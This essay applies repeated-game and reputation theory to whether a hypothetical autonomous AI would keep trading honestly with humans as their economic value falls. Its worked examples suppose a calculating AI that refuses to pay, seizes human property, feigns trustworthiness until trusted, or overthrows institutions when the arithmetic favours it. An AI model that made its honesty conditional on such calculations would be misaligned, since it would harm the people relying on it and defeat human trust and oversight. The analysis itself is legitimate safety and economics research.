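# Would AI Keep Dealing Honestly with Humans as Human Trade Loses Value?

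## The question and the concepts it rests on

People and firms that trade with each other repeatedly often keep their word because cheating would lose them future business. Economists have studied this motive for decades, partly because it can work without courts, police or goodwill. It now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. If an AI one day buys and sells on its own account, the prospect of future trade might keep it honest with humans even if it cares nothing for them. But that only works while humans have something useful to sell it, and many people expect human labor and goods to matter less to AI systems as those systems improve. The question is whether the motive for honesty would survive that change.

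The situation is hypothetical for now. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that under today's law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. Anyone who makes a deal with it can refuse to pay without penalty, and its owner can take whatever it earns. The theory concerns later systems that pursue goals of their own over long periods. A "gain" for such a system means progress toward the goals its behavior reveals, and the argument doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings.

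### A trade in which one side goes first

Suppose a machine shop run by humans makes cooling parts for an AI that operates a data center. The parts cost the shop $10,000 to make and are worth $30,000 to the AI. The two agree on a price of $20,000. The shop delivers on Monday, and the AI is supposed to pay on Friday.

| | AI pays | AI keeps the parts and does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop delivers** | Shop +10, AI +10 | Shop −10, AI +30 |
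| **Shop refuses to deliver** | Shop 0, AI 0 | Shop 0, AI 0 |

By Friday the AI already has the parts. It ends up 10 ahead if it pays and 30 ahead if it doesn't. The difference of 20 is the *gain from cheating*, or D, which is the one-time extra gain from breaking a deal rather than dealing honestly in that period. If the two will never meet again, and nobody else will find out or intervene, an AI that considers only its own gain keeps the money. The shop can work this out on Monday, so it never delivers. Both gain nothing, although the trade would have left each 10 better off. Having the AI pay first doesn't help, because the shop then faces the same temptation.

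The usual remedy is a contract. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, a buyer gets 3 from an honest purchase and 5 from taking the goods and keeping the money. Once the seller can sue, cheating yields only 2, so the buyer does better by being honest. Contracts may be enough for trade in cooling parts, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they can't secure every promise. If an AI promised not to overthrow human institutions and then overthrew them, no court would be left to hear the case. The same problem arises in less extreme cases, whenever an AI is strong enough to ignore a judgment.

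That leaves the kind of deal analyzed in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980). Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. No outsider judges violations or imposes penalties. A later book chapter, *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 2009), opens with old advice to princes that a prudent ruler ought not to keep faith when doing so is against his interest and the reasons that made him bind himself no longer exist. The fear is that AI would behave in much the same way.

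### What future trade is worth

Now suppose the shop and the AI face the same choice every period, with no known final date. The shop delivers as long as the AI has always paid, but after a single breach it never delivers again. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*. The threat is believable because a shop that expects the AI to cheat again does better by not delivering (0) than by delivering (−10).

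To weigh the threat, the AI has to compare money now with money later. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain next period is worth relative to the same gain now. At δ = 0.95, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9.5 today, and a gain of 10 two periods from now is worth about 9.03. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end for outside reasons.

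Write v for *human trade value*, which is what the AI gains per period from trading with humans, compared with having no dealings with them. In the example v is 10. An AI that always pays collects v now, δv next period, δ²v after that, and so on, which adds up to v/(1 − δ). An AI that cheats collects v + D once and nothing afterward. Honesty is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Subtracting this period's v from both sides leaves the basic honesty condition:

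**δv / (1 − δ) ≥ D**

The left side is the discounted value of all future trade, and the right side is the gain from cheating. With v = 10 and δ = 0.95, future trade is worth 10 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 190. Cheating would save the AI 20 but lose it the 190, so it pays the 20.

The result is sensitive to δ. With v still at 10, future trade is worth 990 at a discount factor of 0.99, 90 at 0.9, and 10 at 0.5. The break-even discount factor for the cooling parts is two-thirds. In a well-known game with the same structure, from Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), honoring trust yields 1 and abusing it yields 2, so v and D both equal 1 and honesty is worthwhile once the discount factor reaches one-half.

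The economist Henry Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, with a very high discount factor. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reasons that a digital system has no natural lifespan and can survive through backups, so most of its existence always lies ahead. That seems right for an AI whose position is secure, but not for one that expects its developer to retire or retrain it next year, because backups don't help a system that nobody will run. Salib and Goldstein think that under present law a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals that its makers and users do not share, should expect to be retired or retrained.

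Even when the condition holds, repetition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If the shop never delivers and the AI would never pay, neither has a reason to change course alone, so this outcome can be as stable as the honest one. The condition also assumes that the shop notices a breach and that v never changes. A shrinking v makes honesty harder to sustain, and if everyone can foresee when trade will stop being worthwhile, cooperation may collapse well before then.

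### Why a stronger party might still trade

So far v has simply been a number. Where would it come from, if an AI could do everything better than any human?

The standard answer starts with *absolute advantage*, the ability to produce something with fewer resources than another party. An AI with an absolute advantage over humans at every task might still gain by hiring them, because its time and computing power have other uses. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up to do something. In Filan's interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib describes a tax lawyer who bills $2,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them costs her $1,000 in lost billing. Hiring a preparer who takes an hour and charges $300 saves her $700, even though she is better at the job.

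*Comparative advantage* is the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even if one is worse at producing everything. *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026) gives the example of two growers, Adam and Betty, who can each spend a season on carrots or on bananas. Adam then finds a technology that makes him ten times as productive at both.

| | Carrots, if only carrots | Bananas, if only bananas | Cost of one banana |
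|---|---|---|---|
| **Betty** | 10 | 5 | 2 carrots |
| **Adam, before** | 8 | 2 | 4 carrots |
| **Adam, after** | 80 | 20 | 4 carrots |

Adam now outproduces Betty at everything. But he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, while Betty gives up only 2. She keeps the comparative advantage in bananas, and they can both gain if she trades him bananas for between 2 and 4 carrots each.

Suppose the price is 3 carrots per banana and Adam wants at least the 5 bananas that Betty can grow. He pays her 15 carrots for bananas that would have cost him 20 carrots to grow, so he gains 5 carrots each season. Betty also gains 5, since she could have grown only 10 carrots herself. Now suppose Adam becomes ten times as productive again, so that he can grow 800 carrots or 200 bananas. Betty keeps her comparative advantage, and Adam still gains 5 carrots, because she has only 5 bananas to sell.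 But that gain falls from about 6% of the carrots he could grow to well under 1%.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Comparative advantage bears on whether trade with humans still yields an AI any gain, that is, whether v is above zero. The gain must also be large enough to make honesty worthwhile. The honesty condition is that the discounted sum of future v is at least D.

The answers can differ, as the example of Adam and Betty shows. Adam gains 5 carrots a season from trading with Betty, so at a discount factor of 0.95, all future trade with her is worth 95 carrots to him. Suppose Betty also has a shed of stored food and tools, and grabbing it would bring Adam a one-time gain of 100, after which she would never deal with him again. He does better by robbing her, even though trade would benefit both of them every season, forever. If the shed were worth only 50 to him, he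 would leave it alone, though Betty's comparative advantage would be the same.

If v is zero, the left side of the condition is also zero, and trade gives the AI no reason to pass up even a small gain from cheating. The AI might have other reasons not to cheat, such as concern for humans or fear of punishment.

Without discounting, any positive v eventually outgrows any D, so any gain at all would be enough. A prominent argument by Salib and Goldstein relies on this special case. They compare a successful attack, worth 5,000 to the attacker, with honest exchanges worth 3 apiece, and the trader is ahead after 1,667 exchanges. They leave out discounting and remark in a footnote that including it would in general just mean more exchanges. That isn't quite right, because with discounting the whole infinite series is worth only 3/(1 − δ). Unless δ is above 0.9994, the total never exceeds 5,000,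 however many exchanges there are.

How demanding a threshold of 0.9994 is depends on how often the parties trade. If they trade daily, it means valuing a gain a year from now at about 80% of a gain today, which many human businesses would manage easily. If they trade once a year, it requires almost perfect patience. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, so the exact threshold matters little, but the argument still depends on the size of v relative to D.

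Comparative advantage means that humans add something to what an AI can produce. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that for humans to end up better off than they were before AI, the value of what they add must also exceed the share of resources they need. This condition concerns human welfare, whereas the honesty condition concerns the AI's incentives, but what humans add may be too little to meet either one.

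### Who has argued over this

The participants are often trying to establish different things. Hendrickson, an economist, wants to rebut the claim that machines will end up doing all the work, so his argument is mainly about whether human labor keeps some value. Thompson, also an economist, takes the harder case of a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, and wants to show that catastrophe is not inevitable even if it is misaligned and too strong to punish. In the repeated versions of his model, the AI holds back because humans who are ruined, or who flee to a rival AI, would produce less for it later. It still takes what it wants without paying, so the model supports human survival more than honest dealing. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that peaceful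 trade becomes worth more to the AIs than conflict. They accept that this fails if humans have nothing left to offer.

Writers on AI safety tend to doubt that bargains will hold. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that keeping promises is useful among partners who expect to deal again. But it argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to humans, who could not punish it and could not have verified its commitment in advance. It discusses a single enormous deal, in which humans let an AI grow powerful now in exchange for a share of the universe later. That is more like the one-time sale of cooling parts than the weekly sales, so the argument applies to routine commerce only if such commerce is no longer worth much to the AI. Mohseni thinks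 this will eventually happen, and concludes that mutual benefit cannot replace *alignment*, the work of getting an AI to care about what humans care about. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposing view, has replied that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them. In the honesty condition, Barnett's point is that D may be small as well.

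## Repeated-game theory: honesty when the gains from trade shrink

The honesty condition in the previous section treats human trade value, v, as constant. The AI gains 10 from the machine shop in every period, so it always has the same amount to lose. As people become less useful, v shrinks, and g is the share of it that survives from one period to the next. At g = 0.9, trade that yields 10 this period yields 9 in the next and 8.1 in the one after that.

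The example also needs a different temptation, because the AI's gain from not paying a bill would shrink along with its orders. Suppose the AI now pays its bills on time, but the shop must keep a stock of metal and tools at the data center to fill orders. The AI could seize this stock for a one-time gain of 50. Each period, the shop decides whether to leave the stock there or take it home and stop dealing. For now, the required stock is the same size however much the AI buys.

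### Where the condition fails

An AI that goes on dealing honestly gains vg next period, which is worth δvg today. The following period brings vg², worth δ²vg² today. Each term is δg times the one before it, so the sum has the same form as in the constant case, with δg in place of δ:

**v · δg / (1 − δg) ≥ D**

With v = 10, δ = 0.95 and g = 0.9, δg is 0.855 and future trade is worth 10 × 0.855 / 0.145, or about 59. Without any decline, it would be worth 190. An expected fall of 10% per period therefore removes more than two-thirds of the motive for honesty before the decline begins.

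Since 59 is more than 50, the AI would still leave the stock alone. One period later, v is 9 and future trade is worth 53, which is just enough. After two periods, future trade is worth 48, so the AI would gain more by seizing the stock, even though trade with the shop still yields 8.1 per period, or 81% of its first value. The AI can therefore lose its motive for honesty when humans have become only somewhat less useful to it, if it expects the decline to continue.

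The condition holds for much longer when trade shrinks more slowly. If trade shrinks by 1% per period instead of 10%, future trade is initially worth 158, and the condition holds for more than 100 periods, until trade yields about 32% of what it did at first.

Telser's test for a self-enforcing agreement applies whether the gains from trade are steady or shrinking, because it relies on the expected value of continuing the agreement.

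A very patient AI is safer, but not by much. Even if the AI doesn't discount the future at all, when trade shrinks by 10% per period, all future trade is worth at most nine times what trade yields now. In the example, that comes to 90, and the condition holds for six periods instead of two.

This limit on patience matters because the best-known theorem in the field depends on patience. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) considers players who repeat one game forever. It proves that if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The equilibrium is "perfect", meaning that nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. The result always holds for two players, but for three or more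 it needs a further condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out punishments. For the shop and the AI, honest trade can therefore last on almost any terms that leave both better off than no trade, including terms that give the AI nearly all the gains.

But Fudenberg and Maskin keep the game the same in every period and let the discount factor approach 1. When trade shrinks, the effective discount factor is δg, which would have to approach 1 but can never rise above g. Kim and Li (2022), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Time-Dependent Discounting*, allow discount factors to vary over time, but they still need the factors at all stages to approach 1. A steady 10% decline keeps the effective discount factor at or below 0.9, so their theorem doesn't apply either.

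### Why trade can collapse from the start

The figures of 59 and 53 are in fact too generous, because they assume that honest trade goes on forever. Both parties can work out that it won't. Number the periods from 1 and reason backward:

1. In period 3 and every later period, future trade is worth less than 50 even if all of it takes place. The AI would seize any stock it found. The shop can do the same arithmetic, so it leaves no stock there and trade stops.
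2. In period 2, the AI seems to have 53 to lose. But there will be no trade from period 3 onward, whatever it does now. Its honesty would earn it nothing, so it would seize the stock. The shop foresees this too and leaves none.
3. In period 1, the AI knows there will be no trade in period 2 or afterward. It again has nothing to lose, and the shop never brings its stock to the data center at all.

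Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction* and the resulting collapse *unraveling*. A slower decline doesn't prevent unraveling. If trade shrinks by 1% per period, the last period in which honesty could be worthwhile is over 100 periods away, and the argument takes more steps to get back to the first period.

The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Maskin note that when both players know the game will end after a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to cheat in every round. The shop and the AI have no final round, but *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows that an infinite future isn't enough to guarantee honesty.

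Their example is a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever, in which the weight players put on the next period declines from nearly 1 toward one-half. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round and mutual cheating gives 0. If cheating a cooperator gives 5, the players can't cooperate at all, however slowly the weight declines. If it gives 4 and the decline is slow enough, they can sustain any outcome the folk theorem allows. In terms of v and D, cooperation is worth 2 per round, and once the weight has fallen to one-half, all future cooperation together is also worth 2. The gain from cheating is 3 when cheating gives 5, and 2 when it gives 4. Cooperation unravels if the value of the future will eventually settle below the gain from cheating.

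The same reasoning applies if human trade value falls for a while and then levels off, and in the long run the level where it settles matters more than how fast it falls. At δ = 0.95, a constant v makes future trade worth 19v, so v must be at least about 2.6 for honesty to hold against a gain from cheating of 50. If human trade value falls from 10 and settles at 3, there is no last date and honesty can hold indefinitely. If it settles at 2, trade can unravel from the start.

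*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) suggests that the shop may not be able to save the relationship by offering better terms. It studies a related problem, in which an employer and a worker rely on promises that no court will enforce. Levin shows that the best such contract can often keep the same terms in every period, but that the need for self-enforcement limits how much compensation the parties can promise. An employer will not pay a bonus larger than the future relationship is worth. The model assumes that the parties care only about expected money, can pay each other, and face the same conditions each period. Because they can pay each other, the total future gain limits what they can promise, however they first divide it.

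The shop has some room to do this. If it also gains 10 from trade at first, it could cut its prices until nearly all of the combined gain of 20 went to the AI. Future trade would then be worth about 118 to the AI at the start, and the condition would hold for nine periods instead of two. But the combined gain also shrinks by 10% per period, so the condition fails in the tenth. If both sides foresee that, trade unravels as before. Levin's assumption of unchanging conditions does not hold here.

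### When the temptation shrinks too

Everything so far depends on D staying at 50. Suppose instead that the gain from cheating is always some multiple d of current trade value, so that D = d·v. Then v appears on both sides of the condition and cancels:

**δg / (1 − δg) ≥ d**

The expression no longer contains v or the date, so if honesty pays in one period, it pays in every period, and backward induction has no last date to start from. The table compares the two cases using the same starting numbers.

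| Period | Human trade value | Value of future trade | Gain from cheating, fixed | Gain from cheating, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 22.8 | 50.0 | 19.4 |

The unpaid bill from the previous section is a milder case, with d equal to 2. If the bill shrinks along with the trade, the AI still does better by paying as long as trade falls by less than about 30% per period.

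Which case is realistic depends on what the AI could take. A bill shrinks as orders shrink, and the shop can reduce it further by delivering more often. If it splits a yearly order worth 20 into 52 weekly ones, the AI never owes more than about 0.4, while future trade is still worth around 60. But buying fewer cooling parts doesn't make land and power plants less valuable.

As the trade loses value, the stock left at the data center may or may not shrink. If the AI needs fewer parts, the shop can leave less metal there, and the temptation falls with the trade. But the AI might need as many parts as ever and value each one less, because its own robots can make something nearly as good. The shop then has to leave the same stock in place for a smaller benefit, so v falls but D doesn't.

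Sometimes the parties can do better than keep the two in proportion. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games in which the discount factor approaches zero, and find how slowly it must fall for any cooperation to survive. Benoît and Krishna explain why the available actions matter. If players must choose from a short list of actions, and the one-shot game has only one equilibrium, then whenever they try to cooperate, someone can gain at least some fixed amount by cheating. This is the fixed-D case, in which cooperation unravels. If players can adjust their actions by any small amount, they can scale cooperation down as the future loses weight. In the smooth games that Bernheim and Dasgupta analyze, halving a small amount of cooperation halves its benefit but cuts the temptation to about a quarter. The discount factor must still fall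 slowly, but even one that halves every period falls slowly enough. This doesn't solve the problem in the shop example, because halving the stock only halves the temptation.

Players can cooperate even when everyone knows the final date, if the temptation to cheat disappears altogether. In Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, cooperating changes how the players see the game and makes cheating steadily less attractive. By the later rounds, nobody gains by cheating alone. The players can therefore cooperate to the end, and the threat of losing that cooperation can keep them honest in the first round. This makes more precise Barnett's reply that an AI with no need of humans has less reason to harm them. His reply supports continued honesty only if the gain from cheating falls roughly as fast as the value of trade, or faster.

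Even a temptation to cheat that shrinks in proportion to trade can be too large if trade shrinks fast enough. Economists have worked this out for price-fixing agreements, which have to be self-enforcing because they are usually illegal and no court will uphold them. Each firm keeps its price high as long as the others do, but could undercut them slightly and take the whole market for one period. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, examine such agreements when demand rises and falls. They find that although the gain from undercutting is greatest in a boom, firms have the most trouble colluding in a recession, because a price war then costs them relatively little future profit. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

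Haltiwanger and Harrington's model assumes that the firms know the demand cycle in advance and have equal, constant unit costs (Fabra 2003, *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*). With n such firms, a firm that undercuts the others gains their shares of the current profit, so the temptation is n − 1 times its own share. For three firms with a discount factor of 0.7 and steady demand, future profits are worth 2.33 times the current share, which outweighs the temptation of 2. If demand is going to fall by 10% per period, current profits and the temptation are the same, but future profits are worth only 1.70 times the current share, so collusion fails at once. Demand eventually recovers in their model, but the value of human trade might not.

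Fabra also shows when the result reverses. If firms have little spare capacity, a cheater doesn't suffer much from a price war in a boom, because its rivals can't serve all the customers. Collusion is then harder in booms than in recessions. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, let firms choose their capacity and find a similar reversal in prices when capacity is expensive enough. In both papers, what a firm loses by cheating depends on how well it would do afterward, and the same is true of an AI. It might buy as many parts from humans as ever, but if it could make them itself at nearly the same cost, it would lose almost nothing by being cut off, and human trade value would be close to zero.

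### An end that nobody can predict

Now suppose the value of human trade stays at 10 and then drops to zero all at once, rather than declining gradually. The drop, perhaps caused by a technical breakthrough, has a 10% chance of happening each period, and both sides learn of it at the same moment.

The expected value of trade follows the same path as before, falling to 9 in the next period and 8.1 in the one after that, so future trade is again worth 59 at the start. But until the breakthrough happens, trade still yields 10 and has a 90% chance of surviving another period, so its future is worth 59 every time the AI considers seizing the stock. The honesty condition therefore holds until trade ends and the shop takes its stock home. This takes ten periods on average, whereas there was no trade at all under the foreseen gradual decline.

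Period 20 shows why equal averages lead to such different results. Expected trade value is about 1.4 in both cases. With the gradual decline, trade is certain to yield 1.4, and continued trade is worth 8 in total to the AI, far less than the stock. With the sudden end, there is an 86% chance that trade has already stopped and the stock is gone. In the remaining 14% of cases, trade still yields 10 and continued trade is worth 59. So with the sudden end, the AI can cheat only when it would lose a lot by doing so.

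Researchers use this kind of random ending to give players a reason to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test AI agents in repeated games and flip a biased coin after each round to decide whether there will be another. They stress that rational cooperation requires players not to know when the game will end.

Uncertainty about when trade will end isn't enough by itself to keep the AI honest, however. Suppose the breakthrough could come at any time but will certainly come by the end of period 20, and both sides know this. If they reach period 20, the AI has no future trade to protect and would seize the stock. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, back to period 1. A known date by which trade will surely have ended is sufficient for this argument, even if the parties don't agree on exactly when it will end.

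The risk that trade ends also has to stay low. With the stock worth 50, the AI remains honest if that risk is 12% per period, but not if it is 13%. If both sides expect AI progress to push the risk above that level for good, a last date reappears even though nobody knows when trade will stop. Barlo and Urgun (2011) find a further limit when the discount factor varies at random and can come arbitrarily close to zero. Cooperation is possible in their model, but spells of non-cooperation of any given length are almost certain to occur eventually, however patient the players are at first.

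Cooperation between real traders may also not unravel completely. Backward induction needs the last date to be *common knowledge*, meaning that both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Neyman (1999) proves in *Cooperation In Repeated Games When The Number Of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* that an exponentially small departure from this assumption can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris show in *Time Flies* that players can cooperate when they know how long a game lasts but are unsure how much time has passed. This result fails if one player keeps perfect track of time, so it offers little reassurance when that player is a computer. A little doubt about whether the other party is purely self-interested can also stop the unraveling.

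In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studies two partners who each know privately when they will leave. If their dates are unrelated, they can cooperate up to the last period, and they need no more patience than if neither knew their date. The partner who is about to leave shirks only at the end, because the other doesn't expect it. This arrangement fails if the dates usually coincide, but Salmi shows that the partners can still cooperate for a long time by shirking at random as their own dates approach, provided that the dates are not certain to coincide and the chance of an ending in any one period is small.

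These results suggest that a collapse in the first period is an extreme case, because it requires more shared foresight than a human business and an AI would probably have. But there is still a last date. Once future trade is worth less than the stock, the AI gains by seizing the stock, whether or not anyone predicted when that would happen.

Private knowledge can also leave the humans exposed. Suppose the AI always learns of the breakthrough first and seizes the stock before the shop finds out. In each period the shop then has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing stock worth 50, for an expected gain of 4. The shop could reasonably keep trading on those terms, but on average it would lose the stock after about ten periods of honest dealing.

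## Reputation theory: what treatment of humans tells other partners

Trade between the shop and the AI unravels only if the shop is certain that the AI cares about nothing but its own gain. A real business would rarely be so sure, and might suspect that training has given the AI a fixed habit of paying its bills, even when not paying would serve its goals better. Game theorists call these two possible kinds of AI *types*. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as the beliefs about its unknown characteristics that others use to predict its behavior.

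### How a small doubt can keep a calculating AI honest

The first models of this kind dealt with threats rather than promises. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, describe a monopolist that faces a series of possible rivals. Fighting a rival costs more than sharing the market, so a purely calculating monopolist won't fight the last one, and by backward induction it won't fight any of them. Kreps and Wilson then add a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. A calculating monopolist now fights any early rival so that later ones still think it may enjoy fighting, and rivals stay away until near the end of the series. Milgrom and Roberts get the same pattern when rivals suspect that the monopolist may be following a fixed rule rather than calculating.

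The same reasoning applies to the cooling parts. The shop gains 10 if the AI pays and loses 10 if it doesn't, so the shop delivers if it thinks payment is at least 50% likely. Suppose both sides know that trade will end after 20 periods. The shop thinks there is a 1-in-100 chance that the AI is an honest type that always pays. Otherwise the AI is a calculating type, which considers only its own gain.

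In the last period a calculating AI keeps the money, so the shop delivers only if it thinks the chance that the AI is honest is at least one-half. With two periods left, a chance of one-quarter is enough. At that level, a calculating AI pays one-third of the time, so the overall chance of payment is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or one-half. If the AI pays, the shop raises its estimate that the AI is honest from one-quarter to one-half, which is just enough for it to deliver in the last period.

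The belief the shop needs halves with each additional period. The shop needs 1/64 with six periods left, which is more than 1/100, but only 1/128 with seven. In Kreps and Wilson's general version, partners who need a probability b of good conduct hold back when their belief is below bⁿ with n periods left. The calculating player is certain to behave well if the belief is at least bⁿ⁻¹ and at least one more period follows.

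| Periods left, counting this one | Shop's belief in an honest type if the AI has always paid | Overall chance of payment | Chance that a calculating AI pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 1% | 64% | 64% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 48% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The shop is therefore certain to be honest for the first 13 of the 20 periods. In the last six, it is indifferent between delivering and not delivering, and it delivers two-thirds of the time, just often enough that a calculating AI is sometimes willing to pay.

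The shop's belief doesn't change during the 13 secure periods, because both types of AI pay and payment therefore doesn't help the shop tell them apart. A long record of payment can be a good reason to expect payment next time without being evidence that the AI is honest by nature.

The initial belief can be very small. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a 1-in-1,000 chance is enough until about ten periods remain. With a 1-in-1,000,000 chance, that would rise to about 20. The shop's potential loss matters more. If it has to leave stock worth 50 at the data center to gain 10, it needs a five-in-six chance of honest dealing, and the 1-in-100 belief keeps the stock safe only until about 26 periods remain.

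Reputation can work even if every partner knows that the AI is calculating, provided that this isn't common knowledge. Each partner may still think that others are unsure, and so expect the AI to behave well to protect its reputation with them.

But doubt about types can't make up for trade that is worth too little. Kreps and Wilson show that a monopolist gives in to the first rival if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), where a is its profit from an unchallenged period and a fight costs 1. This is the basic honesty condition with v = a and D = 1. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. As an AI buys less from humans, a good reputation among them becomes less useful to it.

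The results also depend on which unusual type people have in mind. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing that type cleverly, and they note that game theory offers no help with the choice. The outcome for humans depends heavily on whether the suspected type is an AI that keeps every deal or one that keeps deals only with parties it needs.

### What patience can secure

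In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a result that depends much less on this choice. A player faces one short-lived partner after another, and the partners think there is some chance, however small, that the player is a type that always takes the action the player would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, it can expect to do almost as well in any equilibrium as if it could commit, even when partners also consider many other types possible.

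Wolitzky (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course. If the AI always pays, then each time it pays a partner who thought payment less than 50% likely, partners' belief that it is the honest type more than doubles. A belief that starts at 1% can double at most six times without exceeding 100%, so the AI meets at most six distrustful partners. If it is patient enough, the cost of those six hardly matters.

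This proof assumes that partners see what the AI does even when they distrust it. In the trade in cooling parts, a wary shop may never deliver, so it would never find out whether the AI would have paid. Even an endlessly patient AI would then have no way to prove itself by paying. Levine and Fudenberg say their result must change in games where one side moves first, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer.

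The guarantee can also fail when the partners look ahead. Wolitzky explains that such a partner may suspect that the player will behave well only until it is trusted. No amount of good behavior before then can disprove this. People who hesitate to give an AI control of something valuable often have this worry.

A player may also run out of time to build a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that the players' actions can end early, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank defending it. An AI that expects to need humans for only a few more periods has a similar reason not to try to build a reputation with them.

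### Why reputations fade when cheating is hard to detect

So far, anyone who trades with the AI can tell whether it paid. Suppose instead that the AI owes the shop a share of the electricity it saves, and only the AI can measure the savings. An honest AI makes a low payment in 10% of months because of the weather, while an AI that cheats makes one in 50% of months.

If the shop is 99% sure that the AI is honest, one low payment lowers its confidence to about 95%, but a shop that is 99.9% sure drops only to 99.5%. The better the AI's reputation, the less a single lapse damages it, so a calculating AI will begin to cheat now and then. Over the years, low payments come up more often than the weather can explain, and the shop works out that the AI is cheating.

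Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that a reputation almost surely fades when partners see only noisy signals of a player's conduct. A reputation can last forever only if it is for behavior that would be an equilibrium even in a single encounter, and paying a bill voluntarily would not be. This result is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which concerns the player's average gain counted from the start. The reputation may fade so late that a player who discounts the future hardly cares, though its later partners will. When partners observe conduct perfectly, a single breach exposes the player, so a reputation can last.

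Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if doubt about the player's type keeps being renewed. Wolitzky describes a model in which the type has a small chance of changing every period, which is enough to restore the value of a reputation. AI systems might fit that model fairly well, since developers keep retraining and replacing them. Wolitzky also describes partners who can see only recent behavior. A calculating player exploits them each time its visible record is clean, and trust then slowly recovers until the player exploits them again. An AI of this kind would look trustworthy most of the time.

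### Counting trade with everyone else

A good reputation among humans loses value as human trade does. But an AI that cheats humans might also lose trade with other AIs, which could be worth far more. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) studies communities whose members keep changing partners, so a victim may never meet the cheat again. If each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a license, and the community updates it systematically, the threat of a bad label can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone.

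Kandori shows that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation through contagion, even if members know only what has happened to them. A member who is cheated stops cooperating with everyone, their partners do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the cheat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate contagion with large groups where information is scarce. Small groups whose members can observe each other's conduct can instead exclude the offender, as some medieval merchants did.

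Contagion would do little to protect humans whose trade no longer matters. It spreads from one trading partner to the next, so it can reach a dishonest AI only if the AI's victims still trade with someone whose business matters to it. If AI systems buy almost nothing from people, a boycott by cheated humans would not spread beyond humans. For reputation to protect them, other AIs would have to learn of the breach and hold it against the offender.

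Write W for the present value of the AI's future trade with everyone else, and ρ for the share of that trade it would lose after a breach against humans. The honesty condition becomes:

**future human trade + ρW ≥ D**

Suppose trade with humans is worth nothing, W is 1,000, and the AI could gain 50 by seizing what humans own. Then the condition holds only if ρ is at least 5%. A smaller ρ is enough while humans still have something to sell. In the earlier example of trade that shrinks by 10% per period, future human trade is worth about 48 in period 3, so the AI needs to expect to lose only about 0.2% of its other business. By period 10, that figure rises to about 2.7%. If W holds steady and ρ is at least 5%, the condition holds in every period, so there is no final period from which honest dealing could unravel.

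Growth in the AI economy helps only if W grows faster than D. If W rises to 10,000 and human property is still worth 50 to the AI, a ρ of 0.5% is enough. If land and power plants also become ten times as valuable, the threshold stays at 5%. If one AI dominates the world so completely that it has no outside partners, W is zero and the extra term disappears.

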